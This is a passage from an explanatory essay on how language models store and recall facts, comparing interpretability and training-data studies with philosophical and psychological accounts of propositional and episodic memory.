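A single record could explain some of these failures if it grew stronger during training. A weak record might let the model pick Paris out of four options but not produce the name unprompted. Facts that the model first learned to recognise did often fail to become available for other tasks, and Elhelo and colleagues accept that recognition may require less knowledge. Failures in the other direction are harder to explain this way. When the model could already fill in the blank, it still failed to use the fact in another task by the deadline in 24% to 60%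 of cases, depending on the task.

They also tested whether adding a number for the fact to a number for the task would predict the model's log-probability for a right answer. The prediction failed in the final model, where the particular combination of fact and task accounted for another 23% of the variation. This doesn't rule out a shared record, because the effects of fact and task might combine in some way other than addition. The different wordings of each question accounted for even more of the variation, 39%.

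### Switching off one answer to one kind of question

To find out whether the separation exists inside the model, Elhelo and colleagues searched for components that matter to one fact under one task. They trained a mask, a list of 0s and 1s that selects MLP neurons and attention heads. For the capital of France as an open question, for example, they looked for the mask that minimised

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + β L(sparsity)

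Each term penalises the mask for failing to meet one requirement:

- **Necessity:** Switching off the selected components should reduce the model to guessing on the target question.
- **Sufficiency:** The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, then copy in the selected components' activations from a run with the original prompt. The right answer should return.
- **Specificity:** Neither intervention should change the model's answers to other tasks about France's capital, or its answers about other countries under the same task.
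- **Sparsity:** The mask should select as few components as possible, and the number β sets how much this counts.

They then tested the masks on wordings not used in the search. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off the components for a country's official language reduced accuracy on the target task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the other tasks and for the other countries changed by at most 8%. Copying the components' activations into the damaged prompt restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy on the target. Three more models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

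The first version of the search didn't allow masks for the same fact to share components. When the researchers removed this rule, any two masks for a fact still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons, although that was more than ten times the overlap between random selections. Masks for recognition tasks, such as multiple choice, were also harder to separate from the rest than masks for tasks in which the model had to produce the answer.

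Elhelo and colleagues argue against the possibility that the model has one record of the fact and a separate mechanism for reading it under each task. If it did, damaging the mechanism for open questions would affect every fact asked about that way, and damaging the record would affect the fact under every task, but neither happened.

This rules out only the simplest version of a shared record. Suppose one record of France's capital feeds several groups of neurons, and each group passes on the fact for one kind of question. The search penalises masks that disturb other tasks, so it would avoid the shared record and select one of the groups. Copying that group's activations could still restore the answer, because they would carry information from the record. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a group tied to one fact and one task already encodes that fact, so it makes no difference to them whether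 the group is called storage or readout. That is reasonable for predicting what an edit will do, but it leaves open whether the model also has a shared record that feeds these groups.

They acknowledge that other weights may contribute in ways the masks don't capture, and they didn't try to count such groups for each fact. They also studied only fact triples, and for the masks they used only facts the model answered reliably under every task, which left 23 capitals for OLMo 2 7B. Obscure facts, or facts that don't fit into a triple, might work differently.

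In tests of Gemma 2 9B on the countries where landmarks are located, switching off the components in a task's own mask reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first (chain-of-thought reasoning). When the components for the most damaging other task were switched off instead, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning.

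Elhelo and colleagues infer that reasoning draws on the encodings for several tasks. This makes sense, because a model choosing between four countries can first write a sentence about where the landmark is and then read the answer from its own text. But the reasoning ran to as many as 200 tokens with the components switched off, so the damage had more chances to affect the result. That could explain some of the loss from switching off other tasks' components, though it doesn't explain why reasoning helped when the task's own components were off.

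### Missing facts and unreachable facts

If a model can have a fact available for one question and not for another, a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is absent. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but couldn't recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each question *q*, they sampled eight answers and calculated

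g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

They count a fact as *encoded* if g(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off before the answer. They count it as *known* if g(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four of the questions they asked without the passage, two in each direction. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so a model had to be able to name the club given the band, and the band given the club. The combinations give five "knowledge profiles":

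| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. With reasoning, they still failed on 11% to 12%. The gap between rare and popular facts was mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

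Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two prompts, with a passage of about 100 words to help, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. The passage might also help the model guess. But the definitions were the same for rare and popular facts, so they don't easily explain why recall differed between the two groups so much more than encoding did.

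The reversal problem was much milder here than in the 2023 experiments. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one.

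The multiple-choice result doesn't quite support this. If the options for the Boardwalk question include Oasis, the model can check each band in turn using only what it knows about where bands first played. The same method works with the associative matrix, even though the matrix can't produce a key from a value v. Given v and a list of possible keys, we can look up each key and choose the one whose output best matches v. So a model that recognises the answer to a reversed question has the information in some form, but may still have it in only one direction.

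Calderon and colleagues' image of lost keys also assumes that each fact has a single stored record. Their tests examine only the models' answers, so they can't show whether a model has one record that some questions don't reach or several records, one of which is missing. If Elhelo and colleagues are right about task-specific encodings, some "recall failures" may occur because the model has learned a fact for continuing an encyclopedia article but not for answering a question.

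### How reasoning brings facts back

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. These were one-step questions, with nothing obvious to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such questions, using models whose reasoning could be turned on or off without changing the weights.

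The researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that the model could answer at all. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning helped mainly by improving recall rather than by breaking problems into steps.

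Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length mattered, but on the first dataset results declined after about 2,000 tokens of filler.

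The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when they allowed many attempts. For example, when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla". When given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. When given meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to how one idea reminds people of related ones. The example also resembles reciting a memorised list, where each name leads to the next, so it may show how much recall depends on reproducing the order of the training text.

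The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. On the first dataset, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every checked fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of the difference, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Models also don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach models to recall more.

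### Parts smaller than a proposition

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that no part of a network like Network A is the record of one particular proposition. The masks give their opponents some support, because they show that a network with billions of shared weights can still have parts that matter mainly to one fact. Researchers can switch off such a part and remove most of the model's ability to give one answer, while its answers about other countries remain almost unchanged. This comes close to passing the first test from the 1990 debate, which is whether one can remove a single fact and leave unrelated facts alone.

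However, the researchers removed the answer to one kind of question about France's capital, not the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. If Henry has forgotten that his keys are in the refrigerator, he can't say where they are and won't pick the refrigerator from a list. But a model that has lost the components for the open question can still pick Paris from four options.

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Elhelo and colleagues note that psychologists since the 1970s, including Tulving, have found that recall depends on how well a question matches the way someone learned the material. People usually explain these lapses in recall by saying that the person has the belief but can't get at it for the moment. That explanation assumes that a single lasting belief underlies the different answers, and researchers haven't found one using the masks.

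Someone who thinks that models store propositions could answer that all of these parts together make up the record of a proposition, scattered like the word processor's sentence. Researchers could test this by switching off all the parts they have found for France's capital and then asking a kind of question they didn't use in the search, such as what letter the capital begins with. If the model could no longer answer for France but could still answer for Italy, the parts would be functioning together as a record of the proposition. If it could still answer for France, it would have some other way to reach the fact, perhaps a shared record that the masks had avoided.

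## Do the weights record when and where something was learned?

Even if a model held a single record of France's capital, that record might not include how the model learned it. By Tulving's criteria, episodic memory requires the what, where and when of a particular event, together with a sense of re-living it. A model's information about events described in its training text, such as the Battle of Hastings, is second-hand, like the story that the woman in the shopping-mall case heard from her parents. Any episodic memory in the weights would therefore have to be of the model's own past, specifically the occasions when it was trained on particular documents.

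### What one document leaves behind

Plain gradient descent changes the weights θ after each batch of text:

θ ← θ − η g

Here g, the gradient, is the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A batch usually contains text from many documents, and g is an average over all of them. The program then discards g and moves on to the next batch. Developers may keep a log of which documents they used and when, but the weights have no field for a date or a source.

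If each document's correction were fixed in advance, the weights would contain no trace of the order either. The tables for France and Italy add up to the same matrix whichever we add first. In real training, each correction depends on the current weights, so the order matters. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0.5, and each example moves it halfway towards a target, which is 1 for example A and 0 for example B. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.75 and then 0.375. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.25 and then 0.625. Either way, the weight ends up closer to the target of the more recent example.

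But someone who saw only the number 0.375 couldn't work out what had happened, because a single example with a target of 0.25 would have produced the same weight. A large model has billions of weights, so it might retain enough of these effects for researchers to recover something about the order.

### Is a causal link enough for remembering?

Training documents do cause a model's answers, and many philosophers think a causal link is essential to remembering. *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, by Michaelian and Robins, starts from the everyday case of someone who can recall a recent dinner with a friend because they experienced it. Martin and Deutscher developed this idea into the causal theory of memory in 1966. According to De Brigard's *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (2020), many philosophers earlier in the twentieth century had thought that an account of remembering needn't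 mention causes.

As Andonovski explains in *Engrams as Mental Files*, the theory also requires that the experience produce a stored representation of the event, that the person retain it relatively unaltered, and that it help produce the later recall. This stored representation, or trace, also determines which event the person remembers. If someone had two dinners that were exactly alike, she is remembering the one that left the trace producing her current recall.

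These further conditions matter because a causal link alone is not enough. Some forgotten lesson or book also caused a person's knowledge of France's capital. The link can also run through the wrong kind of thing, as when someone can describe an event only because they have just read their own diary entry about it. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl doubts that we can explain how this differs from remembering without supposing that a memory trace provides the link in the genuine case.

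A model's weights are inside the system that answers, so they are more like a trace than a diary. However, the theory requires a trace of one particular event, and shared storage makes that requirement hard to meet. Critics have raised the same difficulty about people, arguing that if memories overlap in the brain, there can't be a separate causal chain from each event to its recall. Andonovski replies that a human memory plausibly has two parts. A stable index in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, points to one event, while a distributed representation in the cortex holds the event's properties. The index would keep the memory tied to its event even if the details changed. Ordinary training doesn't create an index entry for each document, so this reply doesn't apply to language models.

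Other philosophers don't think remembering requires a trace. On their "postcausal" theories, a memory system can accurately represent a past event without information from the original experience. But the system still has to represent a past event, and a model that answers "Paris" doesn't represent any occasion on which it learned the answer.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

An outsider might still be able to find out which documents taught a model a fact. Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this task fact tracing and built a benchmark for it. The most direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. That is far too expensive to do for every document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

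influence = (g_answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

The two g's are the gradients for the answer and the document, and H describes how the model's error curves around its final weights. Without H, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. It is high when training on the document would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

On the 2022 benchmark, tracing methods were worse at finding the right examples than BM25, a standard search method that matches words and doesn't use the model. Later work suggests this is because the text that most influences an answer often doesn't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced 5,415 facts in a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the finished model for a single step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability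 of the right answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Sentences chosen by their influence method raised it by 0.90 points, although many of them didn't state the fact. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a professor in California who shared his first name.

The influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so some of this may be a feature of weaker models. A single training step at the end is also an imperfect guide to how the model first learned the fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that supported the facts the first one knew. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of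 a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common.

Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered reasonably well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model missed 261 facts that the first one knew, or about two in five, but gained some others. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. They may also have missed sentences that used unusual names. Still, the second model got most of the first model's facts right without those sentences, and 66% of the sentences that one influence method ranked highest for the first model mentioned only one half of the fact.

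The causal theory of memory is hard to apply to a model's answers. The theory identifies the remembered event by following the causal chain back to it, but an answer such as "Warsaw" may depend a little on thousands of documents, including many that don't state the fact, so there may be no particular occasion on which the model learned that fact.

### Telling early names from late ones

The one-weight example suggested that recent training might affect a model differently from older training. To look for such an effect, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained a model in a known order. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless strings, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it had learned about them in its original training. They then divided the names into six groups and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta,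 on one group after another, with five passes through each. The examples were questions and answers about details such as when a person was born and what they did.

Afterwards, they asked questions in a form that the finetuning hadn't used, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 13 of 16. Averaging over the names in each group gave six points, c₁ to c₆. The direction from the first point to the last can serve as an axis:

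u = c₆ − c₁

position of group *s* = (c_*s* · u) / |u|

The researchers averaged this direction over several runs and questions. The six groups fell along it in the order of training, and in a two-dimensional view they lay close to a straight line. Choosing the axis this way ensures that the first and last groups are far apart, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the other four. A direction calculated from groups 5 and 6 alone also ordered the earlier groups correctly, although directions calculated from neighbouring early groups misplaced a few. Four finetuning runs with different names produced roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction already existed in Llama before the finetuning.

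The averages lined up, but the individual names overlapped a great deal, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the names from two groups and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring groups, especially early ones. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy on the first and last groups was about 80%.

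A probe might succeed only because recent names produce larger activations or more confident predictions. To check, the researchers chose the probes' training examples so that early and late names matched on six statistics of the activations, including their size. They did the same for seven statistics of the model's predictions, including its confidence. At eight of the last ten token positions, this matching reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. Measures based on longer stretches of generated text explained a few more percentage points. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the model had trained on all the names mixed together from the start, when it had not been finetuned, or when the researchers shuffled the labels. The effect also appeared in models from the Qwen2.5 family and when each training example occurred only once.

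The model could learn to use this information itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model on two groups of names, one after the other, then trained it to answer which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of this extra training. They don't claim that models use this information in ordinary use.

### Why training order falls short of a date

It is unclear whether the signal represents time. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the most recent end, so the signal doesn't record the first encounter. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent. A group's position therefore depends on both how recently and how much the model trained on it. Recency alone doesn't explain the signal, because probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about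 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, when the model had seen every group equally recently.

Names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones, and a direction from "never seen" to "seen" also recovered the training order. The signal therefore looks rather like familiarity. A person may feel they have come across a name recently without remembering where, and they may get the same feeling from a name they met often but long ago.

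In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing memory for a particular occasion. They included every name in both training stages but used different questions in each. For example, the model might see a question about someone's birth in the first stage and one about their occupation in the second. Probes could identify which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and they lost this ability after mixed training. So the lasting signal is tied to the name, and the weights keep very little information about when the model trained on a particular sentence.

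Even the stronger signal contains little information. A two-way answer that is right 90% of the time provides about half a bit, while picking one document out of a billion takes about 30 bits. The result still shows that training can leave readable evidence of the order in which a model learned things, which is surprising because nothing in gradient descent requires it. But the experiments used small models and artificial data, and nobody has yet shown that the same method can recover the order of a model's original training.

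### Teaching a model to cite its sources

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of where it learned something is the training document that contained it. Models asked for references without searching have often invented them. Adding a label for each document to the training text can reduce this problem.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to cite the documents it had learned facts from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After training on these documents, the model practised answering questions about half of them with citations, and the researchers tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's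 first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8%, so the model was not relying only on surnames.

Putting the identifier once at the end of each document worked poorly because the model learned to produce it after the whole document and couldn't produce it after a single fact. The model did much better if it first reproduced the rest of the document, which is another case of information that a model can retrieve only in the way it learned it. Training also had to include each document with its sentences in several different orders.

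Real documents are harder because they express facts in more varied ways. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used titles as identifiers and developed a method called active indexing. Another language model writes questions and answers that train the model to go from a title to the document's facts and from facts to the title. Some of these questions and answers combine material from several documents. The method produced about seven times as much text as the original collection. The table shows the percentage of correct citations, with Qwen-2.5-7B in the first two columns of results.

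| Documents | Title added to each document | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could restrict Qwen's citations to titles in the collection but couldn't restrict GPT-4.1's. Even so, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers while citing none of the expected papers, so a model can answer accurately without being able to cite the source.

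Huang and colleagues tested whether the trained models were just guessing titles that sounded right. They used a model trained only on the invented documents, which gave correct citations 46.7% of the time, and ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning to each question and answer. In the hardest cases, the true title ranked 761st on average, but the model still cited it 40.0% of the time. Guessing helped with the easier titles but can't explain this result.

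Repeated training on documents with their titles attached raised a model's success at naming the title of a complete document from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its success at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. A model has to be trained to connect facts with sources, much as it has to be trained on facts in both directions.

The resulting memory is propositional. A model that cites a paper has learned that the fact appears in that paper, just as a person can know that a quotation comes from *Hamlet* without remembering when they read it. The cited source may not be where the model first learned the fact. Qwen's original training data probably included many of the Wikipedia facts, perhaps from other websites, but the later training taught it to cite Wikipedia for them. Fact tracing tries to identify the documents that influenced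 an answer, and these could differ from the document the model cites, because the citation is itself an answer the model has learned to give.

### Reciting a passage word for word

Verbatim recall looks like a better candidate for episodic memory. If a model can exactly reproduce a passage that occurs in only one document, it must have kept something specific to that document. This is closer to Martin and Deutscher's trace than knowledge of a fact repeated on thousands of pages, because the content is almost unaltered and has an identifiable source.

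The random sequences in Morris and colleagues' capacity tests are an especially clear case, because a model could only have learned them by training on them. But the models saw each sequence many times, and being able to predict its tokens doesn't distinguish the first of those occasions from the last. Similarly, people who know a poem by heart often have no memory of any particular time they read it.

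Recalling a passage that appeared only once in training still wouldn't amount to remembering the occasion on which it was learned. The recalled passage represents whatever it is about, which doesn't include the training step in which the model processed it. An experimenter can use exact recall as evidence that the model trained on a document, but the model itself may lack the information to make that inference about its past.

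### Do models invent answers because they don't remember learning?

The writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, suggests that models give some false answers because they have no memories of learning. He asked Anthropic's model Claude how to do something with a code library for the Ruby programming language, and it invented three commands in a row. Sloan says he would have guessed the same names, but he wouldn't have believed his guesses, because he had no memory of learning them.

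The strongest form of this explanation requires that a model have no information about whether it has encountered something before. The experiments on training order are evidence against that, since unfamiliar names produced different activations from familiar ones. But this signal was mainly for names and was much weaker for particular training examples. In Sloan's case, the library was real and only the commands were invented. A model that recognised the library could treat the commands as familiar too, so a familiarity signal might even make the mistake more likely.

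Chang and colleagues looked for the passages that most influenced 1,592 answers marked as wrong. Only 7.1% of these passages stated the answer the model gave, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor instead of a comedian. Far more matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was often guessing from fragments. This fits Sloan's account of what goes wrong, though it doesn't show that a memory of learning would have prevented the guess.

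People don't seem to need such a memory either. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can usually tell that they don't know it without recalling their geography lessons. Sloan accepts that he can't connect every Ruby command with a time and place, and says only that there is "some tag, some tether". The tag could be a sense of how well he knows each command, which he could have without remembering how he learned it. If so, models may need episodic memory less than they need a more specific sense of what they know and training to act on it.

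Khalifa and colleagues' experiment is a limited test of whether records of sources help. Their model answered 88.8% of questions correctly when an identifier followed every sentence in training, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. However, the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer, and the training documents contained the answer to every question, so declining to answer was never correct. Khalifa and colleagues also restricted citations to identifiers from the collection, as Huang and colleagues did with titles, so even an invented answer would have come with a real source. A better test would include questions whose answers were missing from the training text and would allow the model to cite nothing.

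## Does the context window work as episodic memory?

Suppose a user mentions that her dog Bruno had an injection at the vet on Tuesday. After reading this once, the model can answer questions about the visit for as long as the sentence stays in the context window. If a language model has anything like episodic memory, the context window is a better place to look for it than the weights, which merge the effects of each document with those of many others.

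### How attention finds one earlier passage

For every token a model reads, each attention head computes a key and a value, and the program caches both. When the head processes a later token, it computes a query *q*, compares it with the cached keys and outputs

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and q·kⱼ/√d is the score for token *j*. The shares aⱼ add up to 1, and the exponential function exaggerates the differences between scores. If three tokens score 8, 2 and 0, the first gets 99.7% of the total, so the head's output is almost exactly that token's value.

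The small matrix for France and Italy also paired keys with values, but storing a second fact meant adding it to the same four numbers. The cache has a separate entry for each token. If the user later says that Bruno ran along a beach, attention in the early blocks carries his name to the entries for both "vet" and "beach". A query about his injection can then match the "vet" entry strongly and the "beach" entry only very weakly.

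The cache entries still aren't fully independent, because those for later tokens contain information from earlier ones. Removing only the entries for the sentence about the vet could leave traces of the visit in the rest of the cache. But deleting the sentence from the text and recomputing the cache removes the visit and keeps what the text says about the beach. None of the methods for editing weights removes one item this cleanly.

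### Recalling one thing brings back its neighbours

Psychologists often study episodic memory with free recall, in which people see a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to continue with another that was close to it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The usual explanation for this contiguity effect is that people link each word with a slowly changing mental context, and that recalling the word brings this context back. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2026) cites evidence linking poor episodic memory in some people with amnesia to the loss of this ability to bring back context.

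An influential model of human recall, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), represents the context as a vector that each new word changes a little:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the new word's contribution, β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. If β is 0.6 and the words contribute unrelated vectors, ρ is 0.8. The contexts of neighbouring words then have a similarity of 0.8, those of words two places apart 0.64, and those of words ten places apart about 0.11. The context retrieved with a word is therefore a good cue for its neighbours. It is a better cue for later words than for earlier ones because each word contributes to the contexts of the words after it but not to those of the words before it.

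Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, connected CMR with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "light cat table water … cat", an induction head makes "table" more likely. In one version of the mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous "cat" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. CMR also takes two steps, from a word to its old context and from that context to another word. In GPT-2, the attention scores of induction heads fell with distance from the matching token and were higher for tokens after it than before it, which is similar to the pattern in human recall.

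However, this resemblance didn't carry over to the predictions of larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated the middle one, and measured how likely each of the other words was to come next, averaged over 5,000 orderings. People's recall falls off gradually on both sides of a word. The chat versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma strongly favoured the word immediately after the repeated one and treated most of the others about equally, while Llama showed almost no preference. In Qwen, the probability of that next word fell from 0.42% with one induction head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually increased the preference.

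CMR behaves like this if β is 1, so that the context contains only the latest word and recall follows the order of the list. Induction heads therefore seem better suited to reciting a sequence than to recollecting the circumstances of an event.

### Which passage came first?

A person who remembers two events can often say which came first. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in people and language models, using Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The researchers showed 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days about ten pairs each of 50-word passages, and asked which passage in each pair came first. They also gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the whole novel in the context window, with chapter numbers and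 dates removed, and asked them the same kind of question.

People's accuracy was close to chance when the passages were near each other and higher when they were far apart. Both models showed the same pattern and reached at least 70% accuracy on widely separated passages. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's at any distance, and the larger model beat people only on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

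A model could work out the order from the plot, or remember the novel from its training. To check, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot and produced a text that was almost certainly not in the models' training data. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

They then looked for information about order inside the models. For each attention head, they averaged the values it cached when the model first read a passage, and separately averaged its outputs when the passage reappeared in the question. They looked for a direction along which these averages lined up in the order of the text. To make sure the direction didn't depend on a story, they found it using 60,000 random nouns and tested it on the shuffled novels and a House of Commons transcript.

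In each model, one attention head stood out when passages reappeared. In the smaller model, this head placed 64% of its attention on the passage's original location. The same direction ordered both the head's cached values and its later output by position, so the head seems to retrieve the passage's old position. The direction remained when the researchers switched off the smaller model's explicit encoding of token positions, and a model with random weights had little information of this kind, so the model probably learned it in training.

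To find out whether the models used this information, Pink and colleagues removed it from the head's output *o*:

õ = o − (o·w)w

Here *w* is the direction, with length 1. The researchers removed the signal only at the two passages in the question, so the model's reading of the novel was unaffected. Accuracy fell by 10–15% in both models, which brought the average close to chance. They tried the same removal on every head in the smaller model, and this head was the only one the model needed for high accuracy. When they instead multiplied the signal by 1.75, accuracy rose by up to 9%.

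Smaller experiments gave similar results. In a test with much shorter texts, removing the corresponding head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. When the smaller Llama model had to put four passages in order, removing the head hurt performance much less with a 500-word text than with a 25,000-word one. Models may therefore have other ways to recover order over short distances.

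The intervention is good evidence that the models judge order by returning to the original passages and recovering their positions. It is less clear that they retrieve a context in the psychologists' sense. In CMR, the retrieved context is a blend of the surrounding words and helps a person recall them. The signal in Llama is a single number for how far through the text a passage appeared, and the order task doesn't test whether that number helps the model retrieve neighbouring passages.

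The similar accuracy curves also don't show that people and models use the same mechanism. The people had finished the book up to a month earlier, while the model still had every word in its context window. On short tests, models remember far better than people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and 50 people ten memory tasks, and the models were nearly perfect on all of them. The models could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88.

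### Five properties of episodic memory

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a checklist for episodic memory in language models. In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) require that a system can store information long term, reason about it explicitly, and learn it from a single exposure. The memory must also be specific to one instance and include its context, such as when, where and why it happened. They left out Tulving's sense of re-living an event because they chose properties that would be useful to an AI agent.

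The table summarises their ratings. They rated several methods for each kind of storage, and some of these received different marks.

| Property | Context window | Weights | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | no | yes | yes |
| Explicit reasoning | yes | yes, but unclear for knowledge editing | yes |
| Learning from one exposure | yes | no | unclear |
| Specific to one instance | yes | depends on the method | unclear |
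| Includes context | yes | no | no, or unclear if stored as a graph |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Pink and colleagues write that knowledge editing can learn from a single instance, although they give it a "no" in their table. They also rate external stores rather harshly, since a program can easily save an event that happened only once. They object that researchers rarely test these systems on single events, and that the stored text often lacks details about how the system acquired it.

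By the paper's criteria, the context window lacks only long-term storage. Human working memory gets the same ratings, so by these criteria the window is a form of working memory. But a context window can hold a novel, while human working memory holds perhaps four chunks of information at a time. The window is like working memory in how long it lasts, but more like episodic memory in how much it holds and how it separates events. A developer can save the text and load it again later, but the saved text is then an external store.

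### Uses that training didn't anticipate

Bringing a past document back into the context window can also let a model use it in ways that training on it doesn't. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this with classic experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze but still learned where to find them, though they had no use for this at the time. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place.

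The researchers built a simple version of this test from the reversal problem. They invented 1,000 entities and 20 types of relation, which gave 20,000 facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep". They trained a small transformer on all of them and on 19,800 of the reversed versions, such as "fep are meeker than dax", and held out the other 200 reversals for testing. The model could recall the 200 original facts and could reverse a fact in its context window, but it scored close to zero on the held-out reversals.

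Another model received the relevant training document in its context window, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. It did very well on the same 200 reversals. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did larger training batches. But the model has to learn how to use what it retrieves. Retrieval worked well only if some training examples showed a fact and its reversal together, and without these examples the model got about 12% of the missing reversals right.

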